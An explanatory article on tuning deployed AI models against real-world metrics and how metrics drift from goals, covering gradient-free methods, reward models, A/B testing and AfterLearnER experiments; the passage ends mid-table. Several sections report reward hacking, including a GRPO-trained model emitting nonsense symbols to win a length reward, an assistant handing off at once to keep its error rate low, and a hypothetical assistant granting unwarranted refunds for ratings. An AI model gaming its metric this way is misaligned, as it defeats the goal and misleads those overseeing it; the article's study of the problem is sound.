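# Tuning deployed AI models to real-world metrics, and when the metric parts from the goal

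## Losses, metrics and goals, and why many metrics have no gradient

Companies that put AI models into products often keep adjusting the models after the main training to raise a metric measured in real use. The metric might be the share of readers who click an advertisement, the number of thumbs-up votes on a chatbot's replies, or the proportion of a coding assistant's edits that programmers keep. It stands in for a goal the company cannot easily observe, such as useful answers or sound code. Raising the metric improves the product as long as the metric tracks that goal. If it stops tracking the goal, the metric can keep rising while the product gets worse.

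The standard way of training a model requires calculating how a tiny change to the model would change its score. Most metrics taken from real use don't allow this calculation.

### From the goal to the training loss

For example, a food-delivery company might use an AI assistant to answer customers. When a customer writes that dinner never arrived, the company wants them to get the right remedy under its rules, perhaps a refund, without much trouble. This intended outcome is the goal, but no database records it.

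The company does have star ratings. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The paper's main measure of live performance is satisfaction, the share of four- and five-star ratings among all valid ratings of conversations the assistant handled. A metric is a number like this, which people compute from a model's behaviour or its effects and use to judge the model.

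Ratings arrive slowly and only from live customers, so many teams train a model to stand in for them by predicting how good a reply is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses language models as judges. Each judge reads a conversation and answers a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant's reply was concise. Nubank uses the judges to screen new versions of the assistant before any customer uses them. When a stand-in of this sort supplies the score during training, researchers call it a reward model.

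At the far end of the chain is the training loss, the function that training actually minimises. For the first version of Keeta's assistant, Jiang and colleagues used records of earlier conversations and this loss:

L(θ) = −(1/Z) Σ log π(y_j | y_<j, c; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The y_j are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the assistant wrote in the records, y_<j are the tokens before each one, c is the context, such as the company's rules and the order data, and Z is the number of tokens counted. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what the records contain, and it has no term for whether anyone received their dinner.

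So there are four things here (goal, metric, stand-in, loss) and error can enter at each step from one to the next.

Customer ratings at Keeta can diverge from the goal because most customers never leave one, and those who do may be rating a late courier, the refund policy or the food. Nubank's metrics include the transactional net promoter score, which comes from asking customers right after a support contact how likely they are to recommend the company. They also include the self-service rate, the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without a human. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can usually raise the promoter score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff, leaving the assistant only the easy ones. This may be good for the customers, but the higher score is then no evidence that the assistant has improved.

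In an experiment at Keeta, Jiang and colleagues trained one version of an assistant on pairs of better and worse replies, and it ended up handing conversations to a human in the first turn. It passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, but its confirmed error rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than the 1.97% of the version they later deployed. The error rate was low because an assistant that hands over at once has few chances to make a mistake.

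Replacing a metric with a stand-in loses something too. After their instructions were automatically tuned, four of Nubank's judges matched the bank's own analysts on 73% to 89% of test conversations. The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common answer to that judge's question would have scored 78%. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a learned helpfulness score for customer support matched expert labels about 80% of the time. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated scoring matched human raters on 76% to 92% of objective criteria but on only around 60% of judgments about qualities such as empathy and frustration. This is more worrying, because those qualities probably matter a good deal to an upset customer. The analysts and experts in the first two comparisons are also staff, whose idea of a good reply may differ from a customer's.

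Stand-in metrics can still be useful. Among the eleven versions of Nubank's card-delivery assistant that reached customers, those with fewer failures according to the judges also earned higher promoter scores. But eleven is a small sample, and people had made the changes by hand. Searching through thousands of candidates for those the judges rate highest would test that correlation much more severely.

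The loss trained the first version of Keeta's model to imitate the records, and it passed 93.0% of simulated cases, against 79.0% for the untuned model. But its rate of confirmed errors rose from 5.59% to 6.42%, and its satisfaction score with real customers was 4.6 points below that of the OpenAI model it was meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the company's procedures by imitation, but that old records couldn't teach it to avoid mistakes that arise only when the model itself is running the conversation.

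The satisfaction comparison came from an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. Keeta's mix of customers and its surrounding software changed from week to week, so Jiang and colleagues compared each version only with the older model's results from the same period. Their fifth revision came out 1.7 points ahead, but ratings were so sparse that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large in nearly half of such tests (p = 0.47). They treat the result as a tie. Nubank limits the risk to customers by starting each new version on 1% of traffic. An A/B test can establish that a change moved the metric, but it provides no data on whether the goal moved too.

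### What a gradient is, and how a metric can lack one

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the model. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. If all the slopes are zero, the weights don't change.

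Many metrics are flat almost everywhere. Suppose the delivery company has a small model that flags messages from customers who are owed a refund. Five messages come in, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1. In truth the first three customers are owed a refund and the last two are not. The system flags every message whose probability is above some cut-off, and the company judges it by the F1 score, a common metric that penalises both false alarms and misses:

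F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of customers the system missed. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system flags the first two messages and misses the third, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. The full picture looks like this:

| Cut-off | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
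| between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| between 0.35 and 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| between 0.1 and 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| below 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45 leaves F1 at 0.8, because no message has a probability between those two values. The slope is zero, so a method that follows slopes would stop there, even though a cut-off of 0.38 gives a perfect score of 1.0. F1 also stays at 0.8 if the cut-off is fixed and a change in the weights raises the third message's probability from 0.40 to 0.41.

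Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler (2026), in *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning*, face this problem with rainfall maps, where the metrics count separate rainy areas. They describe the result of any counting or thresholding as flat plateaus with zero gradient, separated by jumps where the gradient is undefined.

The usual workaround is to train on a smooth loss. Cross-entropy, the most common one for this kind of task, averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct answer. For the five messages it is 0.414. Raising the third message's probability from 0.4 to 0.41 lowers it to 0.409, which gives training a direction to follow. But cross-entropy can worsen while F1 improves. If the first message fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while the third rose from 0.4 to 0.51, the loss would rise to 0.446, but F1 at the original cut-off of 0.5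 would become perfect. A team that picks among saved copies of a model by their cross-entropy may therefore miss the copy that does best on the metric, as *Don't stop me now* (2026) notes.

Language models add discrete outputs. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities do vary smoothly with the weights. Then the system picks one token. A small change to the weights usually leaves the picked tokens exactly as they were, until at some point one of them flips and the rest of the reply may go a different way, say towards a handoff instead of a refund. Any metric that someone computes from the finished text inherits those jumps. (The average score over many randomly sampled replies is smooth in the probabilities, which is what reinforcement learning exploits.)

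Nobody can write down the formula that turns a reply into a particular customer's star rating, so nobody can differentiate it. The company can only show the customer a reply and wait for a rating. *MetricOpt* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of metric a black box, meaning that one can obtain its value but can't see how it is produced. Ratings are awkward even for a black box, because the company can't go back and ask a past customer to rate a reply that the assistant never sent. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues decided against using satisfaction as a training reward, although they ultimately judge the assistant by it.

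People who tune models call all of these cases non-differentiable, though strictly a flat function is differentiable, with a derivative of zero. The problem for training is the lack of a usable gradient, whether because the function is flat, because it jumps or because it has no known formula.

### Tuning a model after its training

A deployed model is one that real users are already using. Post-hoc tuning means changing a model, its settings or its outputs after its main training has finished. Moving the refund cut-off from 0.5 to 0.38 is a small example. It changes no weights and needs no gradient, since someone can try several cut-offs and keep the best. With only five messages, the best cut-off might have won by chance, so a sensible team would check it on new messages. Search that uses only the scores of the candidates it tries is called black-box optimisation.

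A large part of the appeal of tuning to real-world metrics is that the metrics don't need gradients. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical models, points out that many choices around training, such as when to stop, can be based on any metric. In two controlled experiments, making those choices with metrics built around clinical needs gave better clinical performance than making them with the training loss measured on held-out data.

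Another reason is that these methods can need few scores and little training. In *Evolutionary Retrofitting*, Videau, Zameshina and colleagues (2024) adjust a small set of numbers in a finished model and report that a few dozen to a few hundred scores are enough, without retraining the whole network. Needing so few scores is very useful when the metric depends on people.

Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until deployment. Customers can't rate an assistant they have never used. Keeta's assistant made errors that appeared only in conversations its own earlier replies had shaped. The company can also change its refund rules at any time, so a reply that was correct last month may now be wrong.

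Tuning a model after training can work better than training it on the desired objective, even where such training is possible. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compared two ways of handling an objective that weights some errors more heavily than others. One was to train on the weighted objective directly, and the other was to train without the weights and then correct the predictions with a formula. The correction scored better on the weighted objective, consistently across training runs. A plausible explanation is that training on the unweighted loss extracted more information from the data, and that the preference between errors could be applied afterwards.

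### Goodhart's law

All such tuning relies on a link between metric and goal that someone observed before the tuning began. The best-known warning about relying on such links is Goodhart's Law, which comes from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to Charles Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), a paper for the bank's July 1975 conference in Sydney on the British experience of controlling the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

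In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls the failure that prompted the law. In the early 1970s, central banks each looked for the measure of money with the steadiest relationship to national income, and hence to inflation, and made that measure their target. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil shocks and a property bust explained some of the breakdown, but it seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen.

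The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence about accountability the year before.

Neither wording is a theorem. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls the original "a throwaway line in a speech", and according to the reposted account, it rested on limited observation with no deeper analysis. Neither wording specifies how hard a metric can be optimised before it stops tracking the goal, or whether the goal then merely stops improving or actually suffers. In the delivery company's old records, high ratings may well go with solved problems. If the company tunes the assistant hard for ratings, the assistant may drift towards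 giving refunds that the rules don't allow, which would please customers and weaken the link between ratings and solved problems. A light adjustment might do no harm. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the damage depends on how much optimising power goes into the proxy, meaning whatever one optimises in place of the goal, and they distinguish four mechanisms by which the link can fail.

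## Ways to tune a trained model without a gradient from the metric

Tuning methods differ greatly in how strongly they select for high scores, which researchers call optimisation pressure. Trying five cut-offs does little to weaken the link between a metric and the goal it stands for, but adjusting billions of weights over hundreds of rounds can weaken it badly. The methods also differ in whether they use the metric itself or only a prediction of it.

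### Reweighting a model's predictions

The approach that needs the least compute changes only how a model's probabilities become decisions. With two classes, a single cut-off is enough, as in the refund example. With more classes, each needs its own weight, and trying every combination soon takes a lot of compute. For five classes and weights in steps of 0.1, a full grid has at least 100,000 combinations, and the team must compute the metric for each.

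Devic, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Plugin Method for Metric Optimization of Black-Box Models*, avoid most of this work by comparing classes two at a time. Their method, CWPlugin, needs the model's predicted probabilities for some tens or hundreds of examples, the correct answers, and a way to compute the metric. It doesn't need the weights, so it also works on a commercial model that its users can only query. For a delivery company choosing between a refund, a replacement and no remedy, it would go like this:

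1. Pick one class as the reference, say "no remedy".
2. Take another class, say "refund", and keep only the examples whose correct answer is one of the two.
3. For some number α between 0 and 1, predict "refund" whenever α times the probability of a refund exceeds (1 − α) times the probability of no remedy. Compute the metric, try other values of α, and keep the best.
4. Give "refund" the weight α/(1 − α), then do the same for "replacement". The reference class has a weight of 1.

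To classify a new message, the system multiplies each probability by its weight and picks the largest product. Suppose the best α was 0.6 for refunds and 0.5 for replacements, which gives weights of 1.5 and 1. A message has probabilities of 0.35 for a refund, 0.25 for a replacement and 0.40 for no remedy. Without the weights, the system would choose no remedy. With them, it chooses a refund, because the refund's product is 0.525 and the product for no remedy is 0.40. Searching for α in steps of 0.1 takes about 40 evaluations of the metric for five classes.

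Devic and colleagues used CWPlugin to adapt a model that predicted Californians' income brackets to Texans. With 50 labelled Texans, the F-measure (F1 averaged over the three brackets) rose from 0.483 to 0.579. A new model trained on the same 50 people reached only 0.515. But an older reweighting method scored 0.576, so CWPlugin barely improved on it. Its lead was larger on a task of sorting tweets by sentiment, where it also beat a freshly fine-tuned language model until there were about 400 labelled examples, after which fine-tuning did better.

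The method sets only one number per class, which limits both the damage it can do and the improvement it can make. If the model gives two messages identical probabilities, no set of weights can separate them. The method also assumes that the team can recompute the metric from stored answers. If the metric were star ratings, 40 evaluations would require 40 rounds of ratings from live customers.

### Searching by score alone

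Black-box search can tune almost any setting of a model. Videau and colleagues describe the usual loop, called ask-and-tell. The search program proposes settings (ask), and the team runs the model with them, measures the metric, and gives the program the score (tell). When the budget runs out, the program recommends its best guess. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next proposal. Random search ignores earlier scores, whereas an evolutionary method makes small random changes to whatever has scored best so far.

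The pressure grows with the number of rounds, and Videau and colleagues give a bound that shows how quickly. Let δ be the chance that one candidate's score on the test sample is misleading by more than some tolerance. If the team fixes 100 candidates in advance, the chance that any of them is misleading is at most 100δ. If the search instead uses the same 100 scores for 10 rounds of 10 candidates, building each round on the last winner, the bound is 10¹⁰δ, because the search could have followed that many paths. The second bound is far too loose to predict anything (a probability can't exceed 1), but it shows why a search that keeps building on its own winners is more likely to find a fluke. It covers only the gap between the sample and the metric, not the gap between the metric and the goal.

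Most of these search methods cope badly with large numbers of settings, and a language model has billions of weights. Evolution strategies are an exception. They replace the metric R(θ), which may be flat or jump, with its average over slightly altered copies of the model:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution. σ sets the size of the random changes, and E means the average over all possible draws. Averaging turns steps in the metric into slopes. In the refund example, the F1 score had a slope of zero at a cut-off of 0.5, but its average over random changes with σ = 0.1 has a slope of about −1, because some changes move the cut-off below 0.4, where F1 is higher, and others move it above 0.6, where F1 is lower.

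The gradient of this average needs nothing from the metric except scores, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) set out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ε R(θ + σε)]

In practice the computer makes N altered copies, scores each one, and updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Z_n ε_n

Z_n is the score of copy n, in standard deviations above or below the average, and α is now the step size, which includes the factor 1/σ. The update moves the weights towards copies that score above average and away from those that score below it.

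In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights this way, using only 30 copies per round. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies for models a thousand times smaller. It is surprising that 30 random directions are enough in a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on only a few effective dimensions, but they leave the question open.

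Sarkar and colleagues have since made training with this method about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many copies, by building the random changes to each weight matrix out of two thin matrices. Each change then covers only a small part of the possible directions, but Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for matrices 4,096 wide, even the thinnest version adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance if the metric is roughly linear near the current weights.

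Each copy gets a single score for everything it does, so the metric can depend on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies for this reason. The score depends on how a model's direct answer to a question relates to its separate answer about its own knowledge, and training that handles examples one at a time can't easily use such a score.

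### Policy gradients

A language model already has randomness in it, because it draws each reply from a probability distribution. Policy gradient methods, a branch of reinforcement learning, make use of that. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply y to some prompt, and let R(y) be the score that this reply would get. The average score is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The weights appear only in π_θ(y). For any given reply, R(y) is just a number, so it passes through the derivative unchanged:

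∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) ∇π_θ(y)

There are far too many possible replies to add up. However, the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This is an average over the model's own replies, so the team can estimate it by sampling replies, scoring them, and averaging. Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which is unrelated to the metric's score, and the result is called the score-function identity. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that the identity requires the probabilities to vary continuously with the weights, though the metric can jump from one reply to another.

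For example, suppose an assistant has a single weight and two possible replies. With probability 0.4 it offers a refund, which would earn 5 stars, and with probability 0.6 it hands over to a human, which would earn 2. The average is 3.2 stars. If the probability of a refund is a logistic function of the weight, then ∇log π is 0.6 for the refund and −0.4 for the handoff. A sampled refund gives a slope estimate of 5 × 0.6 = 3, and a sampled handoff gives 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The expected estimate is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0.72 stars per unit of the weight. This is the exact slope of the average rating, and the calculation doesn't require differentiating the ratings themselves.

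But a single sample would have given 3 or −0.8, and neither is close to 0.72. The method has this variance because it uses only the score's value, not its slope, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score. With 3.2 subtracted from each score, the two estimates become 1.08 and 0.48, which still average 0.72 but are much closer together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the reply being scored.

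The two policy gradient methods that dominate the literature on language models differ mainly in how they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Both stop rewarding an update once it has moved a reply's probability by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction. This limits each step, but the model can still change a lot over many steps.

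Evolution strategies use the same identity as policy gradients, but they randomly sample the model's weights instead of its words.

### Evolution strategies against policy gradients

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO raised it to 55.1% and the better of two GRPO set-ups to 54.2%. Evolution strategies scored highest on all seven models tested.

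Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different ranking, with GRPO winning seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. One comparison used the same task and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as Qiu and colleagues, who had reported at most 14.8% for GRPO and 37.3% for evolution strategies. Abdi and colleagues got 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for evolution strategies. GRPO's results differ by more than 40 points between the two papers, so the ranking probably depends more on the set-up than on the methods. More recent results are nearly equal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *DART-ES* (2026) reports averages of 72.07% for plain evolution strategies, 73.26% for GRPO and 73.53% for its own version, which weights problems by difficulty. That version also used 21% to 51% less memory per processor than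 GRPO.

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ more in their side effects than in their scores. When Abdi and colleagues trained on Countdown with evolution strategies, performance on an older test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after Countdown scores had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained one model on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, but the pattern reversed on a test of following instructions.

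Evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did for similar accuracy, and Hoy and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Most directions in weight space don't affect the task, so differences in score along them are noise, and the weights drift at random. The squared distance from this drift should grow with the number of rounds and shrink with the number of copies, and their measurements fit that prediction almost perfectly. How far a model's weights move is therefore a poor measure of optimisation pressure.

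A better measure is the KL divergence, which records how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))]

The average is over replies from the tuned model, and the KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. Qiu and colleagues used it in a second experiment, where they rewarded a model for short answers. The score was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, regardless of whether the model's answer was right. With little or no penalty on KL divergence, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers didn't intend. Evolution strategies never did this, and one setting reached a slightly higher reward than the best GRPO setting that didn't hack (0.919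 against 0.911), at about half the KL divergence.

Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less likely to exploit flaws in the metric because they optimise the average score over a neighbourhood of models, and a model that scores well through such a flaw rarely has neighbours that also score well. This is plausible, but the evidence is four runs per setting on one simple task. The low KL divergence doesn't seem to hold generally. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, evolution strategies shifted its answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (the unit of KL divergence), compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

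### Training against a prediction of the metric

Cut-offs, black-box search and policy gradients can all use the metric directly. But black-box search and policy gradients need new scores every time the model changes, and GRPO often takes thousands of scored attempts. Few companies could collect that many from customers fast enough to keep up with training, so the usual solution is to tune against a stand-in that predicts the scores.

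*Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) treated an unknown metric as a rising function of a few quantities that are easy to optimise, and estimated from measurements which of them mattered most at each point. MetricOpt, by Huang and colleagues, trained a small differentiable network to predict an image model's metric from tens or hundreds of adjustable numbers inside the model, and used this network to supply the missing gradient. It measured the real metric only occasionally during fine-tuning and filled in the values between. MetricOpt also kept the ordinary training loss, because tuning on the predicted metric alone gave nearly as good a result but took over five times as long in one test.

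With language models, the stand-in is usually a reward model. Most reward models learn from comparisons, because choosing the better of two replies is easier for people than giving a consistent mark out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

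P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = s(r_A − r_B)

where s is the logistic function. The training loss for each comparison is then

L = −log s(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen reply at 1.2 and the other at 0.2, it gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other reply, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The model also can't represent circular preferences, and if two groups of customers want opposite things, it can only average their preferences.

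The second step is to tune the language model with a policy gradient method, using the reward model's output in place of R(y) and subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, which makes it clear what β does:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

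In words, the ideal tuned model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Say the delivery assistant faces a customer who isn't owed a refund. It explains the rules with probability 0.9, for a predicted reward of 1, and gives the refund anyway with probability 0.1, for a predicted reward of 3. The optimum depends heavily on β:

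| β | Probability of the unwarranted refund |
|---|---|
| starting model | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |

So β controls the optimisation pressure. The textbook on learning from human feedback describes teams as spending a "KL budget". It also reports that KL penalties have become less common as more training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and that many projects have switched them off. This is reasonable if the check is close to the goal, but the short-answer experiment shows that even an exact score can be exploited. Qiu and colleagues computed the length directly, without a reward model, and the model trained with GRPO still learned to produce the nonsense symbols.

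Tuning against a reward model adds a second proxy, the predicted metric, on top of the metric itself. Suppose the metric is customers' star ratings. A model tuned on real ratings may please customers in ways the company didn't want, but a model tuned on predicted ratings may not even please them. The reward model learned from ratings of earlier models' replies, so it has less and less relevant data to predict from as tuning moves the assistant towards new kinds of replies. Tuning also favours replies whose ratings the reward model overestimates, because it selects for high predicted ratings.

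An A/B test on live ratings can reveal the gap between predicted and real ratings. Any of the earlier methods would have the same extra gap if a team used it with predicted scores, as teams often do when real scores are scarce.

### Searching over prompts

A team can also leave the weights alone and change the instructions that the model reads before each task. The simplest version is a black-box search over wordings, which uses only each prompt's score. *GEPA* (2025) gets more information from each attempt. It runs the current prompt on a few tasks, has a language model read what happened and write down what went wrong, and then tests a revised prompt based on those notes. A note that the assistant offered a refund before checking the order identifies a specific problem to fix, whereas a score of 0.4 gives the search little information.

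Across six tasks, *GEPA* beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with as few as 1/35 as many scored attempts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts in one comparison. Needing fewer attempts matters a lot when the scores come from people or from slow, expensive tests.

The pressure is probably lower than with weight training, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is already capable of. That may still include plenty of bad behaviour, and a capable model will follow a bad instruction well. However, staff can read the prompt. If the search arrives at a rule such as "offer a refund whenever the customer sounds annoyed", they may notice it before customers do. A similar habit would be much harder to spot in the model's weights.

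### Choosing among versions with live users

The last approach is to build several versions by any means, show them to real users, and keep the one that scores best on the metric. In a plain A/B test, each version gets a fixed share of users until the test ends. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no stand-in for the metric, but it needs a lot of users. By a common rule of thumb, each version needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² ratings, where p is the share of satisfied users and d is the difference the team wants to detect. If 80% are satisfied, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes 6,400 ratings per version, and detecting one point takes 25,600.

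A bandit algorithm shifts users towards the better versions while the test is still running. Thompson sampling, a popular kind, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version. For every new user, it draws one rate at random from each range, serves the version with the highest draw, and updates that version's range with the result. Suppose version A has satisfied 8 of its first 10 users and version B has satisfied 5 of 10. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, B will be served to about 9% of new users, which is enough for it to recover if its start was bad luck.

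A bandit gives fewer users the worse version, but its data are harder to interpret. If it sends most customers to version A just as a week of easy cases begins, the easy cases raise A's average even though A itself hasn't changed. The bandit also updates more slowly when ratings arrive days later.

Choosing once among five versions applies very little selection pressure. But a company that tests five versions every week and builds each new set on the last winner is running an evolutionary search, even if nobody involved thinks of it as optimisation. Its engineers propose the changes and its customers supply the scores. After a year, it has selected on the same metric 52 times.

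### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Can query the metric itself? | Pressure it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs and class weights | Predicted probabilities, and tens to hundreds of correct answers | How probabilities become decisions | Yes | Low: about one number per class |
| Black-box search on a few settings | One score per candidate | A small set of numbers | Yes | Low to moderate, growing with each round |
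| Evolution strategies | Access to the weights, and scores for 30 or more copies per round | All the weights | Yes | High |
| Policy gradients | Access to the weights, and often thousands of scored replies | Usually all the weights | Yes | High |
| Reward model with a KL penalty | Access to the weights, and many human comparisons | Usually all the weights | No, only a prediction of it | High, with β as the dial |
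| Prompt search | Scored attempts, ideally with written feedback | The instructions | Yes | Moderate: limited to what a prompt can bring out |
| A/B tests and bandits | Thousands of users per version | Which version people get | Yes | Low per test, but it adds up |

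## Adjusting a few settings of a finished model: the AfterLearnER experiments

AfterLearnER, short for After Learning Evolutionary Retrofitting, is probably the clearest example of tuning directly on a metric. It is a black-box search over a small set of numbers in a finished model. Videau and colleagues posted the first version in October 2024, and dblp's contents page for *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization, Volume 6* lists a journal version from March 2026.

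The AfterLearnER experiments on speech, a video game, depth estimation and code used a program to calculate every score and involved no live users. The automatic scoring makes it fairly easy to see how the search affected the metric.

### The procedure

1. Choose a few influential numbers to adjust. Videau and colleagues recommend the smallest set that everything must pass through on its way from input to output, such as the scaling of the model's inputs or of its final layer. In practice they made an informed guess.
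2. Choose the metric, and set aside some examples for computing it (the validation set).
3. Run k separate searches. Each has its own budget of trials and uses the ask-and-tell loop. One trial produces one score for the whole validation set.
4. Keep the values with the best validation score from any of the k searches.
5. Measure the metric again on test examples that the search never used.

By default, a program called NGOpt picks a search method based on the number of settings and how many evaluations are allowed. The smallest speech experiment took two hours on one graphics processor.

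### Two constants in a speech system

The speech system compresses a recording into a short sequence of units and then rebuilds the audio from them. The metric was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. The speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0 produced the transcripts, as it does in *textless-lib* (2022), the software library that supplied the system.

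Programmers had fixed two constants in the system's code. One controls the randomness in the component that generates the sound wave, and the other sets the strength of a noise filter. Videau and colleagues tuned both on 75% of the recordings and tested the result on the other 25%. The spread below is the standard deviation across several repeats of each experiment.

| Runs | Trials per run | Word error rate (%) | Spread | Average improvement |
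|---|---|---|---|---|
| untuned | – | 7.84 | – | – |
| 8 | 2 | 7.07 | 0.34 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.31 | 0.39 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 10 | 7.50 | 0.15 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 7.75 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 80 | 7.38 | 0.20 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 40 | 7.80 | 0.15 | 0.5% |

The best result, 9.9%, needed only 16 trials, whereas 200 trials in five longer runs of 40 achieved almost nothing. If the results of repeats follow a bell curve, about 1% of repeats of the best setup would leave the system worse than before, compared with about 40% for the five runs of 40. The 9.9% may be slightly too high, because it is the best of 16 combinations of runs and trials, all compared on the test recordings.

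Videau and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting, in which the search picks values that happen to suit the validation recordings but do less well on others. Many short runs are close to random search, which is less prone to overfitting. The results with four runs fit this explanation up to 40 trials. But at 80 trials, where overfitting should be worse, most of the gain comes back, so there must be another factor too, perhaps just chance.

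### Thirty-five weights in a Doom player

In the video game Doom, the metric was kills per death. Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot had built the agent in 2017 and trained it against 10 computer-controlled opponents, using hand-designed rewards. Videau and colleagues multiplied each of its 35 outputs by an adjustable factor. They tuned these factors against 10 opponents (normal mode) and against 20 (terminator mode). The ratio varies a lot between games, so they gave the search a moving average of the last eight values.

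| Mode | Untuned | Worst set-up | Average set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminator (11 set-ups) | 3.61 | 3.589 | 3.652 | 3.719 |
| Normal (5 set-ups) | 3.31 | 3.329 | 3.392 | 3.447 |

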